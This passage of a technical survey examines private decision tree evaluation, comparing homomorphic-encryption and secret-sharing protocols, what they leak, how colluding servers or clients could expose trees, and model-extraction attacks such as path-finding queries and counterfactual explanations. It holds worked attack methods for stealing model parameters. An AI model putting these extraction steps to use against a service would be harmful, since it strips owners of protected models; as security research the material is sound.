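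The method is fast, but *a* must be smaller than *N*, and Mahdavi and Linkov put SortingHat's limit at 11 bits. This limit affects secrecy as well as accuracy, because a threshold on an 11-bit feature has about 2,000 possible positions, whereas one on a 16-bit feature has about 65,000. For a tree with eight decision nodes, an attacker would have to find 88 bits instead of 128 to know all the thresholds.

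### Four schemes and their costs

After the comparisons, SortingHat passes an encrypted 1 down from the root. Each node multiplies the value it receives by 1 − b for one child and by b for the other, which gives the same path products as in the toy example. SortingHat can also use transciphering, in which the client encrypts its input with an ordinary compact cipher and the server converts it to homomorphic ciphertexts without decrypting it. Cong and colleagues report that transciphering makes communication about 20,000 times smaller. It does this by shrinking the client's encrypted input, and it does not hide the tree any better.

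Mahdavi and Linkov made the encryption parameters independent of the tree. They use path costs, which require only additions, so the multiplicative depth is the same for every tree. One of their two comparison methods handles high precision well. It represents a range of numbers by a few binary prefixes. For example, the prefixes 001, 01 and 1 cover the three-bit numbers from 1 to 7. The number 5 is 101 in binary, so its prefixes are 1, 10 and 101. The prefix 1 is in both lists, so 5 lies in the range. A number outside the range shares no prefix with the list.

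The server can test many prefixes at once, so it can make 496 comparisons of 16-bit numbers in parallel. It evaluated a tree with more than 1,000 decision nodes and 16-bit precision in under 2 seconds. SortingHat took more than 10 seconds for a tree of that size with 11-bit features.

The drawback is a longer reply, which carries a pair of masked numbers for every leaf. Mahdavi and Linkov state that the client learns the prediction and "some hyperparameters", but they don't list them. The number of leaves is probably one. They also report that communication does not depend on the size of the tree, while Cong and colleagues object that the reply grows as 2^d for a tree of depth d. Both descriptions can be true, because the measurements covered trees with a depth of at most 7, whose leaves can fit in a single ciphertext, and the reply grows only when a larger tree needs more ciphertexts.

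The order of the leaves is a more serious concern. Tueno and colleagues shuffle them in their integer version, but neither of the two algorithms printed in *Level Up* includes a shuffle. Without one, the client would find the correct pair in the same position for every input that reached the same leaf. Even if the leaves carried only two class labels between them, the client could tell the leaves apart and map the region of inputs that each one covers. This is an inference from the published algorithms, not a demonstrated attack, and an implementation could easily add the shuffle.

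Liang, Lu and Wang (2024) seem to have had a related problem in mind when they designed a protocol that handles many inputs at once. One step obscures the inputs' positions and results, but they acknowledge that the protocol reveals some hyperparameters.

The later protocol by Cong and colleagues converts the path costs into a single answer under encryption instead of returning a value for every leaf, so the length of the reply no longer depends on the tree. This conversion needs extra levels of multiplication, in proportion to the logarithm of the tree's depth. The parameters therefore again depend slightly on the tree, but a server can hide that dependence by setting a generous limit on depth, which adds much less overhead than padding a reply with dummy leaves.

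All these schemes compare at every decision node. Azogagh, Delfour and colleagues (2022) showed how to follow a single branch instead. Their scheme, PROBONITE, compares at one node per level and then selects the next node under encryption, so the server does not learn which node it selected. The scheme pads unbalanced trees until they are complete, and Mahdavi and Linkov note that it reveals only the depth. Selection takes the most computation because the server has to combine all the nodes that the input could have reached.

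*LCPDTE* (Park, Cha and Lee, 2026) reduced that work by splitting one long search into two short ones, a standard technique. At depth 12, the 4,096 possible positions can form a 64 by 64 grid, from which the server selects a row and then a column. The total work grows with the square root of 2^d instead of with 2^d. At this depth, LCPDTE ran 7.74 times faster than the fastest earlier scheme in the paper's comparison, and the advantage increases for deeper trees.

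The table compares the costs for a complete tree of depth d, where p is the number of bits per feature.

| Scheme | Comparisons per query | Growth of the server's work | Admitted leakage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tueno and colleagues, bitwise | Every node | d × 2^d | None listed, but the simulator receives the depth |
| Tueno and colleagues, integers | Every node | 2^d | Number of decision nodes |
| Cong and colleagues, SortingHat | Every node | 2^d | None listed in the abstract |
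| Mahdavi and Linkov | Every node | 2^d | "Some hyperparameters" |
| Park and colleagues | One per level | p × √(2^d) | None listed in the abstract |

### How noise can reveal the tree

The client can learn from the values it decrypts and the format of the reply, but it can also read the noise. Suppose, in a much simplified scheme, that removing the encryption leaves the noise plus 1,000 times the message. The client then rounds to the nearest thousand and divides by 1,000 to recover the message.

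The client encrypts the message 0 with noise 3, and the server multiplies the ciphertext by a secret constant, 7. The new message is 0 × 7 = 0, which reveals nothing about the constant. But the noise is now 3 × 7 = 21. The client chose the original noise, so it divides 21 by 3 and gets the constant, 7.

Something similar happens in the last step of a tree evaluation, when the server multiplies encrypted path products by the leaf values. Let the leaves of the toy tree have the values A = 7, B = 4 and C = 9. The input reaches B, and the three encrypted products have noise 3, 1 and 2. Before rounding, the reply contains

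7 × 3 + 4 × 1,001 + 9 × 2 = 4,043.

The client rounds this to 4,000 and reads the answer 4. The remaining 43 depends on all three leaf values, including those the input did not reach. If the client knew the noise in each product, it would have the equation 3A + 4 + 2C = 43. Suppose a second query, again ending in B, produced noise of 1, 2 and 4. The remainder would be 51, which gives A + 8 + 4C = 51. Together, the two equations give A = 7 and C = 9.

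A real client does not know the noise in the path products, because it comes from earlier comparisons and multiplications the client did not see. In some schemes, bootstrapping also replaces much of this noise. Both facts make the noise harder to interpret, but they do not guarantee that it is independent of the tree.

The ordinary security of homomorphic encryption protects only the client's message and does not stop a reply from revealing the server's entire computation to the person who holds the key. Circuit privacy prevents this leak. Kluczniak and Santato, in *On Circuit Private, Multikey and Threshold Approximate Homomorphic Encryption*, define it as the requirement that a reply reveal nothing about the server's computation except the result it decrypts to.

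The security proof by Tueno and colleagues does not address this distinction. They argue that a semi-honest client learns only an encryption of the result. But a simulator given only the result would have to produce a ciphertext with suitable noise, and the noise in the real reply may depend on thresholds and leaves that the simulator does not have. A client with the decryption key might be able to tell the simulated reply from the real one. The argument therefore holds only if the encryption scheme has circuit privacy or the server adds a step that provides it.

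Tueno and colleagues consider a malicious client who sends a ciphertext with too much noise. The client could then learn something about the tree from whether the reply still decrypts correctly. They propose that the server check each ciphertext's remaining capacity for computation before it starts evaluating the tree. But a server without the key cannot measure the actual noise. It can only calculate a bound by assuming that the client encrypted honestly, so the check does not fully prevent the attack.

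### Flooding the noise, and what it costs

The simplest remedy is noise flooding. Before sending the reply, the server adds random noise so large that the noise from the computation makes almost no difference. In the example above, the server could add a random whole number between −400 and 400 without affecting the answer, because the total would stay below 500.

That is too little. The tree contributes 43, so the noise in the reply lies between −357 and 443. Values above 400 occur about 5% of the time, and they would be impossible if the tree had contributed nothing. The client could also send the same ciphertext repeatedly. If the server's computation is the same each time, only the flooding noise changes, and it averages out. After about 200,000 replies, the average would usually be within 1 of 43.

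To reduce the 5% to one in a trillion, the server would have to choose from a range about 43 trillion wide. The message would then need a multiplier much larger than 1,000, and each number in the ciphertext would be about 36 bits longer. Larger numbers slow every operation and usually require other parameters to grow to keep the encryption secure.

Flooding is particularly demanding for CKKS, the scheme that LCPDTE uses. CKKS computes with approximate real numbers and does not round the noise away, so the noise affects the last digits of the answer. Kluczniak and Santato proved that flooding can make CKKS circuit private, but only if the noise grows exponentially with the security parameter, the number that sets the intended level of security. They also proved that with substantially less noise, an efficient attack can distinguish some pairs of computations, though it does not reconstruct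 a decision tree.

Other remedies change how the server produces the reply or how the client decrypts it:

- Repeated bootstrapping refreshes the ciphertext several times, usually with a little fresh noise before each round, so that the influence of the original computation shrinks. Bootstrapping is already the most expensive operation in many schemes.
- Re-randomized computation adds fresh randomness during the evaluation itself, so that the final noise does not depend on the circuit.
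- A secure two-party protocol can carry out the decryption, so that the client sees the result and never the noisy ciphertext. This brings back interaction. It also fails to solve the problem for CKKS, where the decrypted answer still contains the approximation error.

Some designers have hoped to avoid flooding by also encrypting the model, under a second key held by the server. The server computes on both sets of ciphertexts and then removes its own layer of encryption before it replies. Kluczniak and Santato call the benefit a myth, because the server still has to flood the noise when it removes its layer, and it needs about as much noise as with a single key.

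Neither Tueno and colleagues nor Mahdavi and Linkov describe flooding or any of these alternatives. The abstracts of SortingHat and LCPDTE don't mention them either, though an abstract might leave out such a step. In *Level Up*, the random numbers that mask each leaf also multiply the noise, which makes it less regular. But these numbers are meant to hide the decrypted values, and no proof shows that they also hide the noise.

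### A warning without a known attack

In *Circuit Privacy*, a post on the community forum of Zama, which develops TFHE software, a user called nmain asked whether someone who decrypts a TFHE result could learn about the computation behind it. The user had in mind a company that offers private predictions with Zama's machine-learning library, Concrete ML, and wants to keep its model secret.

The answer was that TFHE is not circuit private. The first reply noted that a circuit can be extracted through ordinary queries and suggested limiting how many each user can make, since the server can recognize users by the evaluation keys they supply. When nmain asked about noise, a further reply said that plain TFHE should not be used where the circuit contains secret information. It added that there appeared to be no documented attack that used the noise to reconstruct a circuit, but that one might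 still be possible. The exchange dates from 2022 or later.

The warning applies to a tree service because the thresholds and leaf values are part of the circuit. But it concerns a missing guarantee, which is weaker evidence of danger than a working attack. An owner who relies on plain TFHE is assuming that nobody will find a practical way to interpret the noise.

### Neural networks stolen from what the client decrypts

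In *Shuffling is Not Enough*, Kim and Lee (2026) used 5,712 queries to recover all the linear layers of ResNet-20, a small image-recognition network, from TFHE transcripts without error. The leak came from values that the protocol gives the client to decrypt, not from the noise.

The attacked protocol is a hybrid in which the server evaluates each linear layer under encryption and sends the outputs to the client. The client decrypts them, applies the nonlinear step and sends the results back encrypted. This avoids computationally heavy homomorphic operations, but the client sees the output of every layer, not only the final prediction.

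A linear layer is easy to recover from its outputs. For example, the layer y = 3x1 + 5x2 + 2 returns 2 for the input (0, 0), 5 for (1, 0) and 7 for (0, 1). Subtracting the first output from the other two gives the weights, 3 and 5. Recovering a layer with d inputs takes d + 1 queries. *HE-OFT* (Kanpak, Sav and Küpçü, 2026) cites the same number as a reason not to give clients the scores of a linear classifier. In its system, the client receives only the predicted label.

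The hybrid protocol adds noise to each layer's outputs and shuffles them to protect the weights. Shuffling makes it harder to match an output in one answer with the same output in the next, so Kim and Lee recover a summary of the layer that does not depend on the order of the outputs, again with d + 1 queries. The noise does not prevent this, because noise small enough to keep the network working is too small to hide the values. They use the recovered summaries to identify models and trace which models derive from others. Suppressing the information in these summaries would make the network useless for prediction.

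Li (2026), in *On the (In-)Security of the Shuffling Defense in the Transformer Secure Inference*, reached a similar result for language models. The attack matches values from differently shuffled answers, then solves for the weights. It recovered close approximations of weights in Pythia-70m and GPT-2 with queries that cost about $1.

Neither attack recovers a decision tree, and the equations do not apply directly to one, because a tree's answer is constant over a region and then jumps. If x1 rises from 30 to 31 in the toy tree, the answer stays at B and gives no equation for the threshold. The tree schemes above also do not require the client to decrypt the comparison at each node.

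But the more general weakness carries over, because shuffling and limited noise offer little protection once a client can decrypt intermediate values and repeat its queries. Among tree protocols, Kangaroo's comparison is closest to the hybrid design, since it sends the client a masked multiple of the difference between a feature and a threshold.

Forests can also expose intermediate values. By default, Concrete ML has added up the outputs of a forest's trees on the client's side after decryption, with summation under encryption as an option. With the default, the client sees each tree's output, which Wu and colleagues' forest protocol hides with random numbers. An attacker can therefore study each tree separately, even if the encryption has perfect circuit privacy.

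The client's software also needs the scale and offset that quantize each feature into a small whole number before encryption. The client can use them to work out where thresholds can lie. If the scheme divides a feature's range into 256 steps, a split on that feature has at most 255 useful positions. Eight such thresholds contain about 64 bits of information, half as much as eight 16-bit thresholds.

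## Trees handed to outside servers in encrypted or shared form

In the schemes described so far, the server is allowed to read the tree, so its structure has to be hidden only from the client. An owner who hires outside servers has to hide the tree from them as well. Encrypting the thresholds and leaf values does not hide the structure, because a server that sees which nodes it visits can learn how they connect.

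In the array that Bai and colleagues use for the toy tree, the root is at position 0, the second decision node at 1, and leaves A, B and C at 2, 3 and 4. Suppose an operator cannot read any entry but can see which positions the program visits. The inputs (30, 10), (30, 25) and (70, 25) produce the visits 0, 1, 2, then 0, 1, 3, then 0, 4, 4. From these visits, the operator learns that 1 and 4 are the children of 0, and that 2 and 3 are the children of 1, which is the whole topology. Shuffling the array once, before the first query, would change the position numbers but not the connections between the nodes.

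### Fetching a node without learning its position

In *Private Decision Tree Evaluation with Malicious Security via Function Secret Sharing*, Fu, Cheng and colleagues (2024) hide which nodes are visited with the FSSTree protocol. Each array entry holds the positions of two children, a threshold, a class label and a feature selector, which is a row of zeros with a single 1, as in Kangaroo. Leaves point back to themselves and carry a random threshold, and decision nodes carry a random label, so all entries have the same format.

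The owner splits every number in the array into three random-looking pieces that add up to it. The first party gets pieces 1 and 2, the second gets 2 and 3, and the third gets 3 and 1. This is replicated secret sharing. Each party lacks one piece, so it learns nothing alone. The parties hold the client's features in the same form and repeat four steps for each level of the tree:

1. They multiply the features by the selector and add up the results, which gives shares of the feature to test.
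2. They compare it with the threshold and get shares of the outcome.
3. They combine the outcome with the two child positions to get shares of the next position.
4. They fetch the entry at that position, still in shared form.

The fourth step is the difficult one because no party is allowed to know the position. Function secret sharing makes this step possible by splitting a function into two keys. Each key holder can evaluate its half of the function on any input, and the two results combine to give the function's true value. Here, the function is 1 at one position and 0 everywhere else.

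In a simplified version, one party picks a random position in the five-entry array, say 2, and gives the other two parties the strings 01001 and 01101. These differ only at position 2, counting from 0, and each looks random on its own. If the next node is at position 4, the two parties learn only the distance from the random position to the real one, and that distance also looks random to them. They shift their strings by two places, wrapping around at the end, and get 01010 and 01011, which differ only at position 4.

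Both parties hold the same one of the array's three pieces. The first combines entries 1 and 3 of that piece with exclusive or, and the second combines entries 1, 3 and 4. Combining the two results would cancel entries 1 and 3 and leave entry 4, but the parties keep the results separate as new shares. They repeat the procedure for the other two pieces. Real keys are much shorter than the array, so communication stays low, but each party must still process every entry.

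Comparison works in a similar way. The test for whether x is greater than 3 uses the string 00010000, which has a 1 at position 3, counting from 0. The first x digits contain an odd number of 1s exactly when x is greater than 3. Two parties who hold shares of the string can each count the 1s in the first x digits of their own share, then combine the two parities to get the result. FSSTree applies this to masked numbers, so nobody marks the threshold itself.

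Because one of the three parties may be malicious, every entry has a second, authenticated copy, multiplied by a secret number that no party knows. If a party alters an entry or a pointer, the copies no longer match and the other parties abort. Fu and colleagues argue that such tampering could spoil the answer but would not expose the tree.

### What the parties can count

The parties know the length of the array, the number of features and the number of steps. Without dummy entries, they can work out the exact number of decision nodes from the length. The array for the Boston house-price tree, for example, has 851 entries, one for each of its 425 decision nodes and 426 leaves.

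Even someone outside the protocol can tell the number of steps from the running time. On a simulated connection with a round-trip delay of 80 milliseconds, FSSTree took 81.6 seconds for the Boston tree, which has a depth of 30. It took 56.1 seconds for a tree for recognizing handwritten digits, which had 4,179 nodes but a depth of only 20. Both times are a little under 3 seconds per level. The owner can hide the exact numbers of nodes and steps by adding unreachable entries and extra steps.

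Cheng, Gupta and colleagues, in *Constant-Round Private Decision Tree Evaluation for Secret Shared Data*, present a protocol in which the number of communication rounds doesn't depend on the tree's depth. Three servers process all the nodes at once, using one round to select features, two to make comparisons and two to find the leaf. The tree must first be padded with dummy nodes to make it a perfect binary tree.

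To find the leaf, the servers randomly swap subtrees, much as the server does in Wu and colleagues' protocol, but the coin tosses are hidden from every server. The servers then reveal the randomized outcomes to one another and follow them to a leaf whose value remains shared. Each node needs its own coin toss. If all nodes on a level used the same toss, the revealed outcomes would show whether any two of them had the same true outcome, because the toss would reverse both or neither. Ma and colleagues' protocol can use one toss per level because it evaluates only the nodes on one path.

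The five-round protocol took 0.86 seconds for a breast-cancer tree, even with a 160-millisecond delay. The servers learn the padded depth but not the original number of nodes. Because of the padding, the protocol suits shallow trees best.

In *A New Paradigm for Privacy-Preserving Decision Tree Evaluation*, Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) use a single private permutation in place of the repeated private selections that they say account for more than half the overhead of existing protocols. They report a 20-fold improvement over Ma and colleagues' protocol.

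### PVODTE: two servers that never communicate

Li and Zhang's protocol PVODTE (*Silent Guardians*, 2026) uses homomorphic secret sharing to remove messages between the servers. Anyone can encrypt a number under a public key, and each of two servers has its own evaluation key. The servers run the same computation on the same ciphertexts, and each ends up with a number that reveals nothing without the other. The difference between the two numbers is the result, so for the answer 4, they might be 1,004 and 1,000.

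The method can multiply an intermediate result by an encrypted input but not by another intermediate result. It therefore compares two numbers one binary digit at a time, starting from the lowest, and keeps a single running outcome that it multiplies only by encrypted input digits. If the two digits differ, the larger one determines the new outcome. If they are equal, the outcome stays the same. When the method checks whether 6 (110) is greater than 5 (101), the outcome is no after the lowest digit, yes after the second, and still yes after the third.

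Because of the same limitation, the client must select the features. The owner publishes an encrypted table with a row for each decision node and a column for each feature, with a 1 marking the feature each node tests. The client combines entries of this table according to the binary digits of its input to get the encrypted features in the right order. It cannot read the table but can count the rows. For a heart-disease tree with 13 features, the table is 273 KB at 3 KB per cell, so it must have seven rows. Padding the tree to make it complete hides how many of those rows represent real decision nodes.

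Li and Zhang propose that an owner who changes the tree republish only the affected rows, but this could also let clients see which nodes had changed.

The servers find the answer with path costs, which they blind and shuffle before replying. To detect a wrong answer, the client picks a secret number for each query, say 7,919, and sends it to the servers encrypted. The servers return shares of each leaf's value and of its product with the secret number. If the correct value is 4, the product should be 31,676. A dishonest server that changes the 4 to a 5 would have to add 7,919 to the product, but it doesn't know the secret number. The same check can catch an accidental error in one server's share.

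PVODTE took 2.3 seconds for a tree of depth 3, about 20 minutes at depth 13, and 5.3 hours at depth 17. At depth 17, the fastest earlier two-server protocol in the comparison took 12.8 hours over a long-distance connection but 31 seconds on a local network. PVODTE is therefore faster only when the servers are far apart.

### OnePath: speed in exchange for part of the path

*OnePath* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2024) reports online predictions in under 50 milliseconds. Two servers evaluate only the nodes on the input's path, with help from a trusted key centre. The tree's owner pads the tree until it is complete and gives the nodes random numbers. The servers take turns learning which branch the input takes, so neither is supposed to know the whole path. Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that the method cannot avoid leaking part of the path.

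Both servers see the random number of every node they visit, and these numbers stay the same between queries. Over many queries, the servers can link parents to children, as in the five-entry example. A node with only one observed child is probably a dummy, so padding no longer hides the topology.

The published protocol appears to leak more than this. On its turn, the second server chooses a subtree and sends it to the first server, which already holds the entire encrypted tree. The published steps do not include re-encrypting the subtree, so the first server could find it in its own copy and learn which branch was chosen, which it was not meant to see.

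The comparison has a similar weakness. The server that learns the branch sees a × (x − y) + 0.5, where x is the feature, y is the threshold and a is a whole number below 100 that the owner fixes in advance. Suppose y is 50 and a is 7. For three clients with values of 30, 41 and 60, the server subtracts 0.5 and gets −140, −63 and 70. The greatest common divisor of these numbers is 7, so the server can work out that the clients are 20 below, 9 below and 10 above the threshold. If it knows any one client's value, it can also calculate the threshold.

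OnePath hides which feature each node tests by adding pseudorandom numbers to the node's selector. Every client receives the secret seed for these numbers because the client has to supply a correction for each decision node. The client therefore learns the padded number of nodes, although Yuan and colleagues say the number of nodes and the height should be hidden from it. A client who passed the seed to the first server would expose which feature every node in the tree tests.

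| Scheme | Servers | Malicious servers tolerated | What the servers learn about the structure | Reported speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fu and colleagues | 3 | 1 | Array length, number of steps | 15 to 82 s at 80 ms delay, under 4 s locally |
| Cheng and colleagues | 3 | None | Padded depth | 0.86 s for a small tree at 160 ms delay |
| Yuan and colleagues | 2 and a key centre | None | Padded depth, visited nodes, scaled distances from thresholds | Under 50 ms online |
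| Lu and colleagues | Not given in the abstract | Not given in the abstract | Not given in the abstract | 4.5 to 20 times faster than two earlier protocols |
| Li and Zhang | 2 | 1 | Padded depth | 2.3 s at depth 3, 5.3 hours at depth 17 |

The tests used different trees and networks, so the schemes cannot be ranked by their times. Zhao, Zhu and colleagues (2026) still found in *PACT* that existing schemes do not balance privacy and efficiency well in practice.

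### What collusion exposes

All of these guarantees depend on the servers not pooling what they hold. In FSSTree, any two parties have all three pieces of the array between them. In PVODTE, two servers with both evaluation keys can compute shares of every threshold and subtract one share from the other. They would recover the whole tree without the owner being able to tell.

Yuan and colleagues suggest using competing cloud providers, such as Amazon and Microsoft, and expect them to protect their reputations. Li and Zhang suggest the same, adding that the servers need not know about each other and that financial incentives could discourage collusion. These are reasons to expect the providers to behave honestly, but they do not help if an intruder breaks into both.

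The client may also collude with a server. FSSTree follows the architecture of an earlier protocol, Mostree, whose three parties can be the owner, the client and an assistant. In that case, the client and the assistant together hold the entire tree.

PVODTE's security analysis assumes that an attacker controls only one party. But both servers know the random numbers that blind the reply and the order in which they shuffle the leaves. If one server gave these to a client, the client could recover every leaf's value and path cost from a single reply. The path costs reveal the outcome at every node, so the client could then find the features and thresholds by varying its inputs. The check on the answer would not prevent this, because it protects the client, who is colluding.

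Sperling and Kulkarni (2025), in *SONNI*, describe a more direct form of collusion, which they call the Silver Platter attack. They consider neural networks under multi-key encryption, where the client and the model's owner each hold a key and both must help to decrypt a result. The attack has three steps:

1. The server puts the encrypted model parameters in place of the encrypted prediction.
2. The owner applies its key as usual. It cannot see what it is helping to decrypt, because the client's key still protects the contents.
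3. The client finishes the decryption and reads the parameters.

The server can repeat this until the client has the whole model, and every exchange looks normal to the owner. Sperling and Kulkarni propose that the owner hide test calculations among the real ones and refuse to decrypt if the test answers are wrong. For a model with 32,000 parameters, they estimate the chance of failure at about 1.5 in 10^28.

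The attack does not depend on how a neural network computes, so an encrypted tree would be vulnerable to the same substitution if its owner helped decrypt results without checking where they came from. Sperling and Kulkarni do not test the attack on trees.

### Order codes, Bloom filters and divided features

Some schemes are faster because they let a server treat encrypted values almost like ordinary numbers. Order-preserving encryption, for example, gives larger values larger codes, so the server can compare a feature with a threshold without knowing either.

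Xie, Yuan and colleagues, in *On the Gini-impurity Preservation For Privacy Random Forests*, use a scheme that reveals less of the order of the data than order-preserving encryption does. If patients aged 31, 34 and 38 are healthy and those aged 45 and 52 are ill, order-preserving encryption produces five different codes. Their scheme gives the first three patients one code and the last two a larger one. Merging the codes does not make the best split worse, because the split that best separates the labels never needs to fall inside a run of patients with the same label. On 18 of 20 datasets, accuracy was no more than one percentage point below that of an ordinary forest.

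In this scheme the client owns the training data and the server grows the trees, so the server knows their topology, the index of the feature at each node, the code that stands for each threshold and the path of every prediction. Homomorphic encryption protects the labels. Xie and colleagues classify the model as private, but only the actual thresholds and labels can be.

*Secure Decision Tree Inference Using Bloom Filters* (Lalla, 2023) replaces each node's test with two Bloom filters, one per server. A Bloom filter is a compact structure for checking whether a value belongs to a set, with occasional false positives. For a threshold of 15, the tree's owner puts each value up to 15 into both filters or neither, at random, and each larger value into exactly one. Each server's yes-or-no answer is random on its own, but the two answers agree for values up to 15 and differ for larger ones.

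Each server receives its filters in a different secret order and sees the client's feature values in that order, without the feature names. The client undoes both orderings and combines the answers. Lalla states that the client learns nothing about the structure except the depth, but the combined answers contain the outcome at every node, in the same order for every query. A client could therefore find each node's feature and threshold by changing one feature value at a time, as it could if Wu and colleagues' server reused its random choices.

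Lalla also argues that colluding servers could not reconstruct the tree. They could still learn the thresholds, though not the nodes' positions in the tree, by testing every possible value on pairs of filters, one from each server. If both filters belong to the same node, their answers agree up to the threshold and differ above it. Otherwise, the answers agree only at random, so the servers could tell which filters match.

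Other shortcuts expose one part of the evaluation. Li and Zhang describe an earlier two-server scheme that lets the servers see which feature each node tests, and another in which one server holds the decryption key and sees the outcome at each level.

Features may also be divided between institutions. Suppose a bank holds x1 and an insurer holds x2. In a simple form of federated inference, the bank stores the test x1 < 50, the insurer stores x2 < 20, and a coordinator requests their answers as needed. Each institution knows its own thresholds, and the coordinator knows the topology and every path. *Private Learning for Vertical Decision Trees* (Song, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) studies ways to train and use such trees without revealing either party's data or model. Existing schemes based on secret sharing achieve this, but they need many communication rounds.

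### Proving that an answer came from a committed tree

PVODTE's check shows that the servers did not alter an answer, but a client may also want to know that the owner uses the same tree for everyone. With a zero-knowledge proof, the owner can convince the client of this without revealing the information that makes it true.

The owner first publishes a commitment, a short string that fixes the tree without showing it. The owner can produce it by hashing the tree from the leaves up. Each node's hash covers its feature, its threshold, a random number and the hashes of its two children, and the root's hash is the commitment. The random numbers prevent anyone from checking a guess at a small tree against the commitment. With a common 256-bit hash function, the commitment is 32 bytes long for any tree, so it reveals neither the tree's size nor its depth.

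The owner could show that (30, 25) leads to B by disclosing the nodes on the path and the hashes of the branches not taken. The client could then recompute the root's hash, but would also learn both thresholds and the length of the path. A zero-knowledge proof shows only that suitable nodes exist, that their hashes lead to the commitment and that each comparison is correct.

The client checks the proof against a public description of the calculation. This description has a fixed number of levels, which reveals an upper bound on the tree's depth. If the owner used a different description for each path length, the client would learn the length of every path. A proof about one path need not reveal the number of nodes in the tree, but a proof that processes the whole tree once to cover many predictions reveals an upper bound on that number too. The owner can raise either bound to hide the true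 figure, but the proof then takes longer to generate.

Usually, whoever generates the proof can read the tree, so the proof hides the tree's structure only from the client. Li and Zhang suggest, as future work, that outside servers could generate a proof jointly. Even colluding servers could not then change an answer without being detected, but the proof would not protect the tree.

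## What the answers reveal, and what a dishonest client can add

A zero-knowledge proof can show that an answer came from the committed tree, but it does not reduce what the answer reveals. Every scheme described so far gives the client a prediction, and a client who collects enough predictions may be able to rebuild the tree. A dishonest client may learn even more by sending input that the protocol's designers did not expect. Cryptographers know how to prevent that kind of cheating, but their methods do not stop a client from learning about the tree through ordinary queries.

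### Finding the leaves one by one

Tramèr and colleagues (2016) describe a path-finding attack on decision trees, which uses each answer to identify the leaf that produced it. The attacker starts from any input and varies one feature at a time, keeping the others fixed. For each feature, the attacker queries both ends of the range and searches between them for the points where the answer changes, which are the edges of the leaf's region. Any new answer found along the way comes from another leaf, which the attacker explores next in the same way.

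Suppose the toy tree's features take whole numbers from 0 to 100 and its three leaves give three different answers. The attack could go as follows:

1. The input (30, 25) gives B. With x2 fixed at 25, x1 = 0 gives B and x1 = 100 gives C. The attacker halves the interval repeatedly, querying 50, 25, 37, 43, 46, 48 and 49, and finds that the answer changes at 50.
2. With x1 fixed at 30, x2 = 0 gives A and x2 = 100 gives B. Another search by halving finds the change at 20. Leaf B therefore covers x1 < 50 and x2 ≥ 20.
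3. To explore leaf C, the attacker moves to (100, 25), where the edge at x1 = 50 is already known. Both ends of the range of x2 give C, so x2 has no effect here.
4. To explore leaf A, the attacker moves to (30, 0) and searches along x1, which gives 50 again. No unexplored answers remain.

The whole attack takes 28 different inputs. Checking only the two ends in step 3 is enough because a leaf's region is a box. If two inputs that differ in only one feature reach the same leaf, every input between them does too.

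In the worst case, the number of queries grows as l² × n × log₂(b/ε), where l is the number of leaves, n the number of features, b the width of a feature's range and ε the resolution of the search. Each of the l leaves needs a search along n lines, each line can cross up to l regions, and finding each edge takes log₂(b/ε) halvings. Halving ε therefore adds only one query per edge, while doubling the number of leaves can quadruple the total.

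The attacker gets a list of boxes, which does not always determine the tree. If four leaves form a two-by-two grid, a tree with x1 at the root and one with x2 at the root fit it equally well. The list also omits repeated tests of a feature on one path, because a box records only the tightest bounds.

An attacker has more trouble when leaves share a label, because the attack can then miss whole regions. Suppose a tree returns "no" for x1 below 30, "yes" from 30 to 49 and "no" from 50 upward. An attacker who starts at 20 and tests both ends of the range gets "no" each time, concludes that x1 has no effect and never finds the middle leaf.

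### Ten trees in 2026

Sander and colleagues reran the attack on ten newly trained trees, using the published code and giving the attacker only the predictions. They started with a coarse resolution ε and halved it after each run. They stopped when the copy was perfect, a run took more than an hour, or ten runs in a row gave the same fidelity. The table lists the best run for each tree.

| Tree | Output | Features | Leaves | Queries | Fidelity |
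|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Appliances | Number | 25 | 158 | 28,088 | 1.00 |
| CT slices | Number | 144 | 235 | 145 | 0.03 |
| Iris | 3 classes | 3 | 9 | 24 | 0.95 |
| Parkinson's | 2 classes | 10 | 17 | 407 | 0.89 |
| Musk | 2 classes | 70 | 116 | 9,386 | 0.84 |
| Spam | 2 classes | 45 | 207 | 3,305 | 0.82 |
| Breast cancer | 2 classes | 13 | 20 | 597 | 0.81 |
| Heart scans | 2 classes | 21 | 26 | 438 | 0.73 |
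| EEG eye state | 2 classes | 14 | 227 | 3,612 | 0.64 |
| Diabetes | 2 classes | 8 | 126 | 193 | 0.54 |

The two regression trees show how quickly the attack's workload can grow. For the appliances tree, l² × n is about 624,000 before multiplying by the logarithm, but the attack needed only 28,088 queries, presumably because most lines cross only a few regions. For the CT tree, l² × n is nearly 13 times larger, and the attack ran out of time.

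On the classification trees, the attack tended to stop too early, probably because different leaves share the same label. Exploring a leaf of the diabetes tree takes about two queries for each of its eight features, so 193 queries cover roughly a dozen of its 126 leaves. With two classes, a fidelity of 0.54 is little better than guessing. An attacker who could read an enclave's branch history copied all ten trees perfectly, so the trees were not too complicated to steal.

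### Confidence scores and incomplete queries

The attack worked better in 2016 because the answers contained more information. BigML, a commercial prediction service, returned a confidence score with each label, and Tramèr and colleagues used the pair to identify the leaf that produced the answer. In a tree trained on tax records, all 318 leaves had different pairs, and the attack copied the tree's predictions perfectly with 101,057 queries. In a tree trained on a survey about steak, the 193 leaves had only 28 different pairs among them, and the copy agreed with the original on 92% of test inputs.

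BigML also accepted incomplete queries. If the client left out a feature, evaluation stopped at the first node that tested it, and the service returned a value for that node. With the toy tree, an empty query stops at the root. A query with only x2 = 25 also stops there, but one with only x1 = 30 reaches the second node, so the root must test x1.

Such queries let an attacker extract the tree from the top down, including the order of its nodes, if different nodes return different values. The queries distinguish the toy tree from the three-node tree that gives the same answers to every complete input. They also reduced the number of queries needed for the tax tree to 29,609 and raised the agreement for the steak tree to 100%. In a live test on BigML, Tramèr and colleagues used a second account to copy their own 26-leaf credit-scoring tree. The attack took 1,150 queries and less than 11 minutes.

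The ideal functionality for PDTE takes a complete input, so a protocol that implements it faithfully does not accept incomplete queries. But an owner can store the label and the confidence score together as the leaf's value, and the protocol would then deliver both to the client with perfect security.

### Explanations make extraction easier

Some services also explain their predictions. A counterfactual explanation is the nearest input that would have received a different prediction. For a refused loan, it might be the same application with just enough extra income to be approved. This gives the client a point on the edge of a region, which a client using path-finding has to find by binary search.

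*From Counterfactuals to Trees* (Khouna, Ferry and Vidal, 2025) shows how to copy a model exactly from counterfactual explanations. The attacker asks about the center of the input space, splits the space where the explanation changes a feature, and repeats this in each part. The attack requires the service to return the nearest counterfactual within any region the attacker specifies. If a region contains none, every input in it gets the same prediction.

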